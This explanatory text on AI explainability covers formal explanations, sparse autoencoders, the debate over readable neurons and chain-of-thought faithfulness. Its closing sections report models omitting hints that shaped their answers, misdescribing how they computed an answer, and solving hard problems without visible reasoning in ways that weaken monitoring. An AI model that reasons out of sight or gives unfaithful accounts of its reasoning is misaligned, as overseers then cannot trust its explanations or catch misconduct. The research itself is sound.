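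In an example that Boumazouza and colleagues give, two wrong classes have budgets of 10 and 20. Three features could contribute:

| Feature | Towards class 1 (budget 10) | Towards class 2 (budget 20) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 8 |
| B | 7 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 3 |

FAME frees features in order of the largest share each would use of any one budget, starting with the smallest. C comes first because it uses at most 30 per cent of any budget, and A comes next with at most 40 per cent. Together they use 5 of the first budget and 11 of the second. Adding B would bring the first total to 12, which is over budget, so B stays fixed and becomes part of the explanation.

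The bounds are very loose if every pixel may change at once. FAME therefore first limits how many pixels may change, which tightens the bounds enough to free some pixels. It then recalculates the bounds with those pixels free and looks for more pixels to free.

Boumazouza and colleagues compared FAME with VERIX+ on four small networks that read handwritten digits or traffic signs. One of the digit networks has just 20 hidden units. The table shows the average number of features in an explanation and the average time to find it:

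| Network | VERIX+ | FAME |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 features, 13.9 s | 225 features, 8.8 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 features, 56.7 s | 122 features, 5.6 s |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 features, 56.2 s | 333 features, 5.3 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 features, 185.0 s | 322 features, 7.4 s |

FAME was faster than VERIX+ on all four networks and found smaller explanations on three. Its explanations can be smaller even though only VERIX+ guarantees minimal ones, because minimal explanations can vary greatly in size. Running VERIX+ on FAME's result for the convolutional digit network removed about eight more features but raised the time to 34 seconds.

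FAME also produced the first formal explanations for a ResNet, a type of network in which some layers add their input to their output. The network classifies 1,024-pixel photographs from CIFAR-10. Boumazouza and colleagues allowed each colour value to change by up to 2/255 of its range, the same amount used in the network's adversarial training. Exact methods ran out of time or memory on this network.

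A single round of bounding freed only about 5.5 pixels on average. Repeated rounds freed 476, leaving an explanation of about 548 pixels, and took about 32 minutes per image on a powerful graphics processor. The full procedure, which adds a final check of individual pixels, freed only 241 on average and left about 783. Boumazouza and colleagues don't explain why it freed fewer. The guarantee holds in either case, but the explanation may include unnecessary pixels because looser bounds make harmless pixels look risky.

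### Why some explanations are harder to find

Finding the smallest explanation for a decision can be hard even when people can read the model. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) summarises earlier results for decision trees, which reach a decision through a series of simple questions. Finding the smallest abductive explanation for a tree's decision is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. It is harder still for a neural network, because even checking a proposed explanation is a difficult verification problem. The smallest contrastive explanation is quick to find for a tree, but finding one for a network is NP-hard.

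Asking for a guarantee that holds with, say, 70 per cent probability allows smaller explanations, but they can be harder to find, because fixing another fact can lower the probability. Suppose a bank refuses only people who have an existing loan and no job, and the four combinations are equally common. Dina has a loan and a job, so the bank approves her. If we fix nothing, the probability of approval is 75 per cent. Fixing her existing loan lowers it to 50 per cent, and also fixing her job raises it to 100 per cent.

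Freeing features one at a time no longer works reliably, because fixing another feature can lower the probability. Suppose the algorithm starts with both of Dina's features fixed and frees her job first. The probability is then only 50 per cent, below the required 70, so it fixes her job again. It then frees her loan, which keeps the probability high enough, and stops with her job as the explanation, even though the probability would also be high enough with neither feature fixed. Finding a minimal explanation of this kind is NP-hard even for decision trees.

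Bassan and colleagues prove that the problem is much easier if the explanation concerns all customers instead of one. They average over all customers to measure how well a set of features determines decisions. With no features fixed, two of the bank's customers chosen at random get the same decision 62.5 per cent of the time. If the two match on whether they have a loan, this rises to 75 per cent. Fixing more features never lowers this average, so removing them one at a time does lead to a minimal set.

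For any fixed collection of examples, this takes polynomial time even for a neural network, so the time doesn't grow exponentially with the number of features. One can also come within a constant factor of the smallest set. For a single customer, Bassan and colleagues show that no such approximation is possible in general. The result for collections helps an auditor who wants to know which features the bank relies on overall, but not Dina, who wants to know about her own case.

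### What the guarantees leave out

A proof covers only the specified property and region. Ana's certificate shows that errors of up to 0.05 would not have changed the decision, but it does not show that approving her was right.

The region can also include impossible cases. Izza and Marques-Silva point out that exact tools usually treat every combination of inputs as possible. A tool might therefore hold an applicant's age fixed only because the decision would change for a 19-year-old with 30 years in the same job. Adding a rule that excludes such cases could shorten the explanation, but someone has to know the rule and write it down.

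Many proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, which could matter if a score is very close to the threshold. Some tools account for rounding, including PyRAT, which came third in the 2025 competition.

A guarantee also doesn't make an explanation understandable. The 548 pixels that FAME keeps are more than half the picture, and the guarantee holds only if the other pixels change very slightly. Looking at the kept pixels would tell a person little about why the network saw a cat. It would tell them nothing about what the hidden units compute, because an abductive explanation, like SHAP's scores, depends only on the network's inputs and outputs.

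*Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that uses some information from inside the network and can give explanations that relate several features to each other. It can require chosen hidden units to stay on or off, as they were for the original input, which leaves the solver fewer cases to consider. If we require h2 to stay off, as it is for Ana, we get the explanation "debt is no more than income, and 2·income − debt is above 0.5". This explanation covers many more applicants than a small region around her would. The method works on deeper networks than earlier logic-based methods could handle, but Kolárik and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations "remain large and complex" and need further processing, such as visualisation, before people can interpret them.

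Frontier language models are far too large for these exact methods. Networks with trillions of parameters are thousands of times larger than VGG-16, while the largest layer of FAME's ResNet has about 102,000 weights. The property to prove is also much harder to state, since nobody has a formula for a helpful answer. A proof that one particular output is correct, such as a computer-checked mathematical proof, avoids both problems because it doesn't have to cover the network that produced the output.

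### Shorter proofs from understanding

Understanding how a network works can make a proof about it much shorter. Suppose the interview network's scores are whole numbers from 0 to 10. One way to prove that it always agrees with the readable program is to run it on all 121 pairs of scores. Someone who notices that it roughly computes the larger score can instead write out its three possible formulas and check that each falls on the correct side of 5. If the scores went up to 1,000, the first proof would need about a million runs, but the second would be hardly any longer.

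Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues tried this on small transformers in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained the networks to output the largest number in a short list, then proved lower limits on their accuracy. There are about 16.8 million possible lists of four numbers from 0 to 63. Testing them all gives the exact accuracy but doesn't explain how the network finds the largest number. The shorter proofs relied on the researchers' discovery that the network gives more weight to larger numbers and copies the one with the most weight to its output.

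Gross and colleagues tested 102 ways of constructing such proofs on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of how the network works, and more faithful accounts gave tighter limits. This offers a way to measure an interpretation, because a correct and reasonably complete account of a network should help prove something about it with far fewer calculations.

The main obstacle was that the weights contained many small deviations from the simple mechanism the researchers had described, with no pattern that a short proof could use. These deviations might largely cancel out in practice, but a proof has to allow for the worst case for each one unless that case can be ruled out. The worst cases add up from one step of the network's computation to the next, so the guaranteed accuracy can be far below the real accuracy. A larger network has more steps over which they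 can add up, and researchers would first have to work out its mechanisms.

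## Can researchers read the mechanisms inside a network?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to identify the computations a trained network performs, including in networks with billions of weights. They look for parts of the network that have a meaning, then try to work out how those parts produce an output together. For example, knowing how a small transformer finds the largest number in a list makes it much easier to prove things about that transformer.

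The obvious parts to start with are the hidden units, which these researchers usually call neurons. But many neurons are polysemantic, which means they respond to several apparently unrelated things. A famous example, in an image network called InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* mentions "poetry" and "dice" as another such pair. It also reports that GPT-4 wrote short descriptions of about 307,000 neurons in the language model GPT-2, but only 5,203 of the descriptions, under 2 per cent, each accounted for more than half of the variation in its neuron's activations.

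### How features could share neurons

Superposition would explain this, since a neuron that several features share will respond to all of them. Suppose a network has two neurons but needs to record whether a text is about football, tax or cookery. It can give each subject its own pattern of activations:

- football: (1, 0)
- tax: (−0.5, 0.87)
- cookery: (−0.5, −0.87)

To check for a subject, a later layer multiplies each activation by the matching number in the subject's pattern, adds the products and applies ReLU. A text about football produces the activations (1, 0). The sum is 1 for football and −0.5 for both tax and cookery, and ReLU turns the negative values into 0. The two neurons have therefore stored three features without error.

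A text about the taxes that football clubs pay produces the sum of two patterns, (0.5, 0.87). The readings for football and tax are then about 0.5 each, half of what they should be. A text about all three subjects produces (0, 0), so the information about all of them is lost. This arrangement works well only if the features rarely occur together. That is plausible for language, since each sentence mentions very few of the possible subjects.

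Both neurons in this example are polysemantic, but neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. In Smolensky's encoding of "John loves the girl", four units stored only four numbers, yet each unit depended on both people.

### Sparse autoencoders

If features share neurons, researchers have to separate them before they can study them. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the first network's activations as a much longer list in which most entries are 0. From the activations x, it computes the list f and then uses f to reconstruct x:

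- f = ReLU(W₁·x + b₁)
- x̂ = W₂·f + b₂

Training adjusts the autoencoder's weights and biases to minimise:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ fᵢ

The first term is the squared distance between the real activations and the reconstruction. The second adds up the entries of f, which favors using few of them, and λ sets the weight of this term. Each entry is a candidate feature, and the matching column of W₂ is its pattern. Researchers keep these columns at a fixed length because otherwise the autoencoder could lower the second term by shrinking every entry and enlarging the patterns to compensate.

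The first term alone can't determine which combination of topics produced the activations. For example, (0.5, 0.87) could come from 1 unit of football and 1 of tax, or from 2 of football, 2 of tax and 1 of cookery, since equal amounts of all three cancel out. This is Saba's objection that a combined list can be split in infinitely many ways. The penalty in the second term favours the combination of just football and tax, because its entries add up to 2 instead of 5. But that answer is right only if the network represents few things at a time.

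To find out what a feature means, researchers read the passages that activate it most and check what happens when they change its activation. In 2024, Anthropic found a feature in its model Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers set the feature's activation to a very high value, the model generated text about the bridge in unrelated conversations, including claims to be the bridge.

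Autoencoders also lose information, so a language model gets worse at predicting the next word when researchers replace its activations at one layer with an autoencoder's reconstruction. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that the model usually becomes as bad as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. To follow features through several layers, researchers have to make several such replacements, which may make its predictions even worse.

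It is also unclear how useful the features are. Christopher Potts, a Stanford linguist who works on interpretability, notes in *Methodological disaster zone* that even simple baselines beat sparse autoencoders on AxBench, a benchmark for detecting concepts in a model and steering its behaviour.

### Features in an untrained network

In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a test much like the one that exposed flaws in some heat maps. They trained autoencoders on language models whose weights were random numbers, so the models had learned nothing. Another language model then described each feature and used the description to predict where the feature would be active. By this measure, the features of random and trained models were similarly interpretable across layers and model sizes.

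This is probably because text itself has plenty of structure. Even a random network gives the word "Dallas" a characteristic pattern of activations, so an autoencoder can find a feature for "Dallas" and a person can label it correctly. The label describes a real property of the text, but the network does nothing useful with that property.

This result shows that a high score for readable features is weak evidence about what a network has learned. Researchers also need to compare the score with that of a random network, or show that the network uses the features. The result does not show that the features of trained networks are meaningless. A random network has no feature that makes it talk about bridges when asked about something else.

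### From Dallas to Austin

A list of features does not explain how they combine to produce an answer. Anthropic's 2025 paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues) traced several computations in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model correctly completed with "Austin". It might have worked out that the state is Texas, or only have learned to associate Dallas and "capital" with Austin.

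The researchers first trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. It predicts the output of the model's layers of neurons, whereas an autoencoder reconstructs the activations it receives. Theirs had 30 million features, which they then used in place of Claude's neurons to build a replacement model.

For each prompt, the researchers copied the attention pattern from Claude's own run into the replacement. This pattern determines how much information each position in the text takes from earlier positions. They also copied over a correction for whatever the features had got wrong. With both held fixed, one feature's direct effect on another is its activation multiplied by a constant, so the researchers could calculate all these effects, discard the weak ones and group similar features by hand.

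The resulting diagram had these main steps:

- Features for "Dallas" and "state" activated features for Texas.
- Features for "capital" activated features that make the model name a capital.
- Both groups activated features that make the model say "Austin".

There was also a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to have used both the two-step route and the shortcut.

The corrections guarantee that the replacement gives the same answer as Claude on this prompt, so the match is not evidence for the diagram. The evidence comes from interventions on Claude itself. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features found with a similar prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento". Features for British Columbia produced "Victoria", and features for the Byzantine Empire produced "Constantinople". These are essentially interchange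 interventions, and the results are hard to explain unless Claude first represents the place and later looks up its capital. However, some of the swaps needed unusually strong activations, so they don't show that the features work in exactly this way under normal conditions.

The method leaves out much of what the model does. Without the corrections, replacement models of this kind matched the original model's output in only about half of cases. The method also takes the attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why the model drew information from one word and not another. Lindsey and colleagues said the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even their successful examples captured only a small part of the mechanism. Understanding one short prompt could take a person several hours.

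A diagram for one prompt may also explain little about how the model handles the next. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) argues more generally that the representations a language model can put into words act as a "global workspace", a term from psychology for a limited store of information that many separate mental processes can use. If so, researchers could reasonably look to intermediate results like "Texas" to explain many different answers, although a model might also rely on representations that it cannot put into words.

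### "Already clean"

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders are worth using only if researchers can't understand neurons directly. Nick Cammarata helped persuade the field that they couldn't. He worked on the early studies of InceptionV1 and later started the OpenAI project that described GPT-2's neurons. In October 2026, by then at the interpretability company Goodfire, he said that he and others had misread the evidence. His *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers can understand most neurons directly, in models with up to trillions of parameters.

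Cammarata's case starts with a circuit that he and Chris Olah found in InceptionV1 in 2019. In it, a feature for cars seemed to spread out among unrelated neurons for dogs. They took this to mean the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to retrieve. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit with the right structure. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, adds that he now thinks the famous neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape that both contain.

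Almost none of the neurons in the network's last layer had been easy to interpret. Cammarata blames design faults that overloaded the later layers, along with weak tools for studying them. He retrained the network with later design improvements but the same size and training data, and reports that 99 to 100 per cent of the last layer's neurons became easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones used broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than packing unrelated things together, which superposition would predict.

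Cammarata's estimates for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. A neuron in such a model can have a positive or a negative activation, with opposite effects on later layers, so he counts the two "poles" separately. About 90 per cent of poles had one main function, another 7 per cent had two related functions, and he did not yet understand 2 to 4 per cent.

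He attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron's new functions develop from its old ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might well conclude that it combined two things at random.

The disagreement with superposition is about whether there is a reason a neuron combines particular features. If a network packs features together only because they rarely occur at the same time, we learn almost nothing from the combination, and "cats and cars" could just as easily have been "cats and teapots". If a neuron's jobs grow out of each other, each combination has an explanation. Watching neurons during training is a good way to decide between these views. Judging finished neurons is riskier, because almost any two things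 have something in common and a researcher can invent a connection afterwards. Cammarata accepts that his percentages depend on what counts as "one thing" and on how many weak activations the researcher considers, and he warns against relying on the exact numbers.

Stevinson and colleagues produced superposition in small networks, where it made attacks possible, so it can occur even if he is right about InceptionV1. His argument casts doubt on how much superposition ordinary trained networks contain.

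### Testing the neurons

In November, Goodfire published more systematic evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token (a word or part of a word) to a few of many groups of neurons called experts. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in the chosen experts to 0 on each token, the model's loss in predicting text rose by only 2.9 per cent.

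They then grouped the occasions when a neuron mattered into "modes", based on which earlier neurons had activated it and which later ones its output had affected. Most neurons had one mode, or one that was far more important than the others. One neuron responded mainly to Colorado, but also had a rare mode for tornadoes.

Finally, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which Tigges and colleagues tested in three ways:

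- A judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95 per cent of the time against random text.
- The judge estimated the neuron's activation on each token. Switching the neuron off had made the model worse, and putting these estimates in its place undid 73 per cent of the damage that such estimates could possibly undo.
- The description was enough to write passages that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text.

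The 95 per cent figure is less impressive than it sounds, because random text is an easy comparison. A judge who thought the Colorado neuron responded to every American state would still do well, since most random passages don't mention a state. A harder test would use passages about other states, such as Utah and Kansas.

Accuracy can also mislead when a neuron rarely fires. Suppose it fires in 100 of 100,000 passages, and the judge is right about 95 per cent of the passages where it fires and 95 per cent of those where it doesn't. The judge will correctly predict firing in 95 passages and wrongly predict it in 4,995, so fewer than one in fifty of its positive predictions will be right.

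The 73 per cent figure is better evidence that the descriptions capture what the neurons do, because a wrong description should not repair the model. But it covers only strong activations. Tigges and colleagues found that a neuron's weaker activations are less important to the model and harder to describe. They also accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

### Judging a neuron by its output

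A neuron that responds to seemingly unrelated inputs might still have only one function. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellows programme, examined both what activates neurons and what they add to a model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, is active for questions about a password-cracking program and about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron makes the model more likely to say "John", which is the answer to the Gospel question and part of the program's name, John the Ripper. An automated description of when the neuron fires did not mention "John".

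Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they studied how models recall facts, they usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact. Knowledge can therefore be spread across many neurons and still be readable.

This supports Cammarata's view that researchers gave up on neurons too early. It also shows that how interpretable a neuron looks depends on what researchers ask about it. The "John" neuron looks polysemantic when they ask what activates it, but clear when they ask what it contributes.

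### Larger models use more neurons

Goodfire's sparsity figures come from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It allowed every model the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss and calculated how many neurons each had to keep per token.

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed for each token still rose. The same thing happened in all four families of dense models, which are models without experts:

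| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

A researcher who spent one second on each of the 286,000 neurons would need more than three days to check them all for a single token. Even if 90 per cent of them had one clear function, that would leave more than 28,000 without one.

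The study also qualifies Goodfire's figure of 7.8 per cent, which excludes one expert that the model uses on every token. Tigges and colleagues left that expert untouched, and if we count it, the model kept about 18 per cent of its active neurons. By ranking all the neurons together, inneratom-ai reduced this to 12 per cent for the same rise in loss.

Expert neurons may look selective partly because the router has already sorted the tokens. In two other mixture-of-experts models, sorting the same tokens with a simple clustering method instead made the neurons look almost as selective. That may not apply to the model Goodfire tested, where the router's choice depends much less on what the token is.

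All of this is consistent with the claim that individual neurons are readable. But a large model can have too many neurons for a person to read, so even readable neurons may not be enough for a person to follow what the model does unless other models do most of the analysis.

### The objections

Some prominent interpretability researchers were unconvinced by Cammarata's essay. According to *Media Monitor*, Potts considered it little more than a hunch that did not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, thinks that researchers can explain less than 0.01 per cent of what happens inside the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic idea of their progress. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture much. IBTimes UK's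 *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports Nanda's complaint that the essay stretches the word "readable". Cammarata accepted that some people had taken his claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

These critics accept that neural networks may be explainable. A year earlier, Potts had argued in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that they can be explained, pointing out that they are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built. Nanda doubts whether complete explanations are worth the effort they would take. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain that his team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to solving particular safety problems.

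All three responded before the November studies appeared. The evidence that single neurons often have describable functions can no longer fairly be called "little more than a hunch." Hilton's objection is less affected, because researchers can know what many neurons respond to and still understand very little of how a model reaches its answers.

A later objection concerns the text on which researchers test their descriptions. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that people wanted to look inside models to anticipate harmful behaviour in new situations. Explanations should therefore work on unusual inputs, such as gibberish, patterns the model has to learn from the prompt itself, and prompts designed to get around its safety training. They should also reveal more than reading the prompt would. Knowing that a Colorado neuron fired adds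 nothing if the prompt already mentions Colorado. The "Texas" feature in the Dallas example passes this test because the word is not in the prompt and changing the feature changes the answer.

### What a description is worth

A description of a neuron can be a prediction of when it fires, an account of what it causes, or a meaning from which claims about the whole network follow. On the loan network, "debt in excess of income" is all three for h2:

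- It predicts the unit's activation exactly, for every applicant.
- It identifies a cause. Setting h2 to 0 raises the score of the applicant with debt 0.8 from −0.7 to −0.1.
- It helps prove something about the network. More debt can only raise h2, which counts against the applicant, and can only lower h1, which counts in her favour. More debt therefore never turns a refusal into an approval.

For large language models, there is now good evidence of the first kind, at least for strong activations on ordinary text. The swapped states in Claude and Goodfire's simulated neurons provide some evidence of the second kind. A neuron can pass the first test and fail the second because later layers may not use it, just as the later layers of a random network don't use its readable features.

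Evidence of the third kind is almost entirely missing. In a July 2024 post on its Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic had already asked how researchers could get from understanding parts of a model to understanding all of it. The short proofs about small transformers needed an account of every part, because small unexplained deviations added up. Goodfire's descriptions deliberately leave out most activations. Leaving them out raises average loss by only 2.9 per cent, but they might still matter in the rare situations that safety researchers worry about.

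Partial understanding is still useful for finding problems. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons to help an auditor find hidden behaviours that further training had added to a model. Neurons also helped show that most of the methods they tested for making a model forget hazardous knowledge seem to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. As detectors of harmful text, neurons generally did better than a keyword search but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

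An auditor could discover from a single readable neuron that a bank's model approves everyone named Smith. But to show that the model has no such rule, she would also have to account for all the neurons she can't read.

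## Does a language model's written reasoning explain its answer?

Tracing how a language model completes one short prompt can take a researcher several hours, but many models now write out steps in plain language, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model finding the perimeter of a right-angled triangle with shorter sides of 5 cm and 12 cm. The model writes that it needs the third side, that 5² + 12² = 169, that the square root of 169 is 13, and that the perimeter is 5 + 12 + 13 = 30 cm.

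A model's written reasoning looks just like a derivation. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it "pre-interpreted" because it already consists of claims in a human language. A reader can dispute any of these claims, as the loan officer disputed the one about Ben's repayment record. If the reasoning also matched what happened inside the model, researchers would have much less need to study its neurons.

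### Steps without rules

The bank's rule-based system can't conclude "approve Ana's loan" unless both conditions of Rule 1 hold. A language model has no such rule connecting one written step to the next. It uses all the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next token, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. It produces the word "therefore" in the same way as any other word, and the words after it don't have to follow logically from the earlier steps.

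The written steps can affect the answer, because the model takes them as input when it produces later words. But a model can also reach its answer without following the written steps, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out. The question is part of the input too, so the model may work out the answer directly from it, in its activations, and write steps that have no effect on the answer.

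Mistakes in a model's written reasoning sometimes show that its answer didn't come from that reasoning. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which a model calculates the length of a triangle's longest side as 16, then adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" to the other two sides and gets the right perimeter. If the model had followed its written steps, it would have used 16 and got the wrong perimeter, so it must have got 13 from somewhere other than the text.

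Sometimes a model's written explanation looks plausible, and only a study of its internal computations reveals that it reached the answer differently. When Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, they found that it partly relied on learned approximations, such as adding something near 36 to something near 60. When they asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the standard method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

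Barez and colleagues consider a chain of thought faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they led to the answer. It doesn't have to report every internal calculation. They also want the reasoning to be logically correct, but this seems to be a separate quality, since a faithful account of bad reasoning would contain bad reasoning.

### Inserting a hint

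Researchers can test faithfulness by giving the model a reason for its answer that they know about. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different option. If the model switches to that option, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

Turpin and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in 2023. According to Barez and colleagues, they arranged the options in a prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked the option in that position, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent. The models wrote detailed arguments for the wrong answers but never mentioned the pattern.

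Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested newer models trained to reason at length. The researchers added a hint to the prompt, such as "the answer is C", and asked the model to justify its choice. Barez and colleagues report that the models usually chose the suggested answer, even though they would often have chosen another without it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent.

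These rates depend on the test. In another study that Barez and colleagues cite, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-V3, which lacked the same training in reasoning, mentioned them 7 per cent of the time. That training seems to help, but R1 still left out the hint in about two cases in five.

### Cutting and altering the reasoning

Researchers can also change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this with a 175-billion-parameter model in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. In one test, they cut off the model's reasoning after each sentence and asked for an immediate answer. In another, they inserted a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there.

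One question described an imaginary population in which 30 per cent of people own a television, and 24 per cent of those owners have at least four. Asked what percentage of the whole population has at least four, the model correctly multiplied 0.3 by 0.24 to get 7.2 per cent. When the researchers changed the 24 to 20 in the model's written reasoning, it calculated 6 per cent, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67 per cent. The altered step clearly affected the answer, but nothing in the text justified choosing 4.67 per cent, and another option, 7.2 per cent, was closer to 6.

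The table gives results for five of the eight question sets. The last column shows the share of answers that changed when the researchers cut the reasoning short, averaged over the places where they cut it.

| Questions | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Answers changed by cutting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 44% |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 26% |
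| Exams in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 68% | 71% | 12% |
| Completing a text (HellaSwag) | 71% | 66% | 12% |
| Easy school science (ARC) | 96% | 96% | 2% |

On the science questions, the model nearly always gave the same answer whether or not it had written reasoning first. On the algebra problems, the reasoning changed the answer more than 60 per cent of the time. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a model relies more on written steps when it does badly without them. Consistent with this, larger models relied on them less on most tasks, and models relied on them less for easier addition problems.

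Two further tests suggest that the content of the reasoning mattered when it improved the answers. Replacing the text with rows of dots did not raise accuracy, so extra computing time alone does not explain the improvement. Rewording the text left accuracy about the same, so the improvement probably did not depend on information encoded in the exact wording.

None of these tests is conclusive. If cutting text from the reasoning doesn't change the answer, the model may have ignored that text, carried out the same steps internally, or had a second way to reach the answer. If the answer does change, Barez and colleagues point out that the edited text may be unlike anything the model would normally write, which can make its behaviour unpredictable.

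### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Critics say the hint tests are too strict. Suppose the bank uses a language model to assess applications, and Ana's file contains a note that the branch manager expects a refusal. The model writes that her debt is almost as high as her income, then refuses her. If the bank replaces this reasoning with dots, the model approves her, so the reasoning did contribute to the refusal, even though it never mentions the note.

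Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, would say the missing note makes such reasoning incomplete but doesn't prove it unfaithful. They ran hint tests on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using hints such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning omitted it at least 80 per cent of the time. They then replaced the reasoning in these apparently unfaithful cases with dots. This changed more than 20 per cent of the answers in many settings, and 60 per cent in one. They also found that a hint could influence the answer through the reasoning without being mentioned there, as the note does in Ana's case.

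Zaman and Srivastava also asked the models for many answers to the same question. With the professor's hint, one model had a nearly 90 per cent chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, while the other two stayed below 50 per cent. They take the first model's result as a sign that it had left the hint out for brevity. But a model that mentions a hint in only 13 per cent of its attempts would reach about the same figure, since 1 − 0.87¹⁶ is 0.89, and a user normally sees only one attempt. When the hint was in the prompt's formatting or metadata, extra attempts hardly raised the chance of a mention.

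Zaman and Srivastava are right that leaving out a hint doesn't make the written steps irrelevant. But the hint test counts only cases where the hint changed the answer, so reasoning that leaves out the hint always omits something that affected the answer. Ana would probably care more about the manager's note than about anything the model wrote.

### When a model needs to write things down

The strongest case that written reasoning explains a model's answer comes from tasks that are too hard to do without it. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of operations in sequence before it produces the next token. It can write down an intermediate result and then use it as input, much as a person uses paper for long multiplication. If a task needs more steps than the layers can perform, some of the work has to pass through the text. Barez and colleagues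 accept that reasoning may be more faithful on hard tasks for this reason.

Written reasoning can be useful even if it leaves things out. Someone monitoring a model for misconduct needs only a sign of it in the text, such as a plan to delete a log file. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective than watching only its actions and outputs, and that longer reasoning is usually more informative. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several laboratories, recommended investing in such monitoring but warned that it misses some misbehaviour and might not keep working.

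A written argument can also justify an answer, even if the model reached that answer some other way. Anyone can check a triangle's perimeter by following the written steps. But the reasons a model gives for refusing a loan are harder to check, because there is no agreed way to calculate who deserves one.

### Harder problems without visible steps

By late 2026, models could solve much harder problems than before without writing out their reasoning. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did this with maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026). The limit for the earlier models tested was about 6 minutes. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents this as part of a wider decline in the properties that make monitoring possible. AISI's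 technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that some of these properties are weakening faster than the institute expected.

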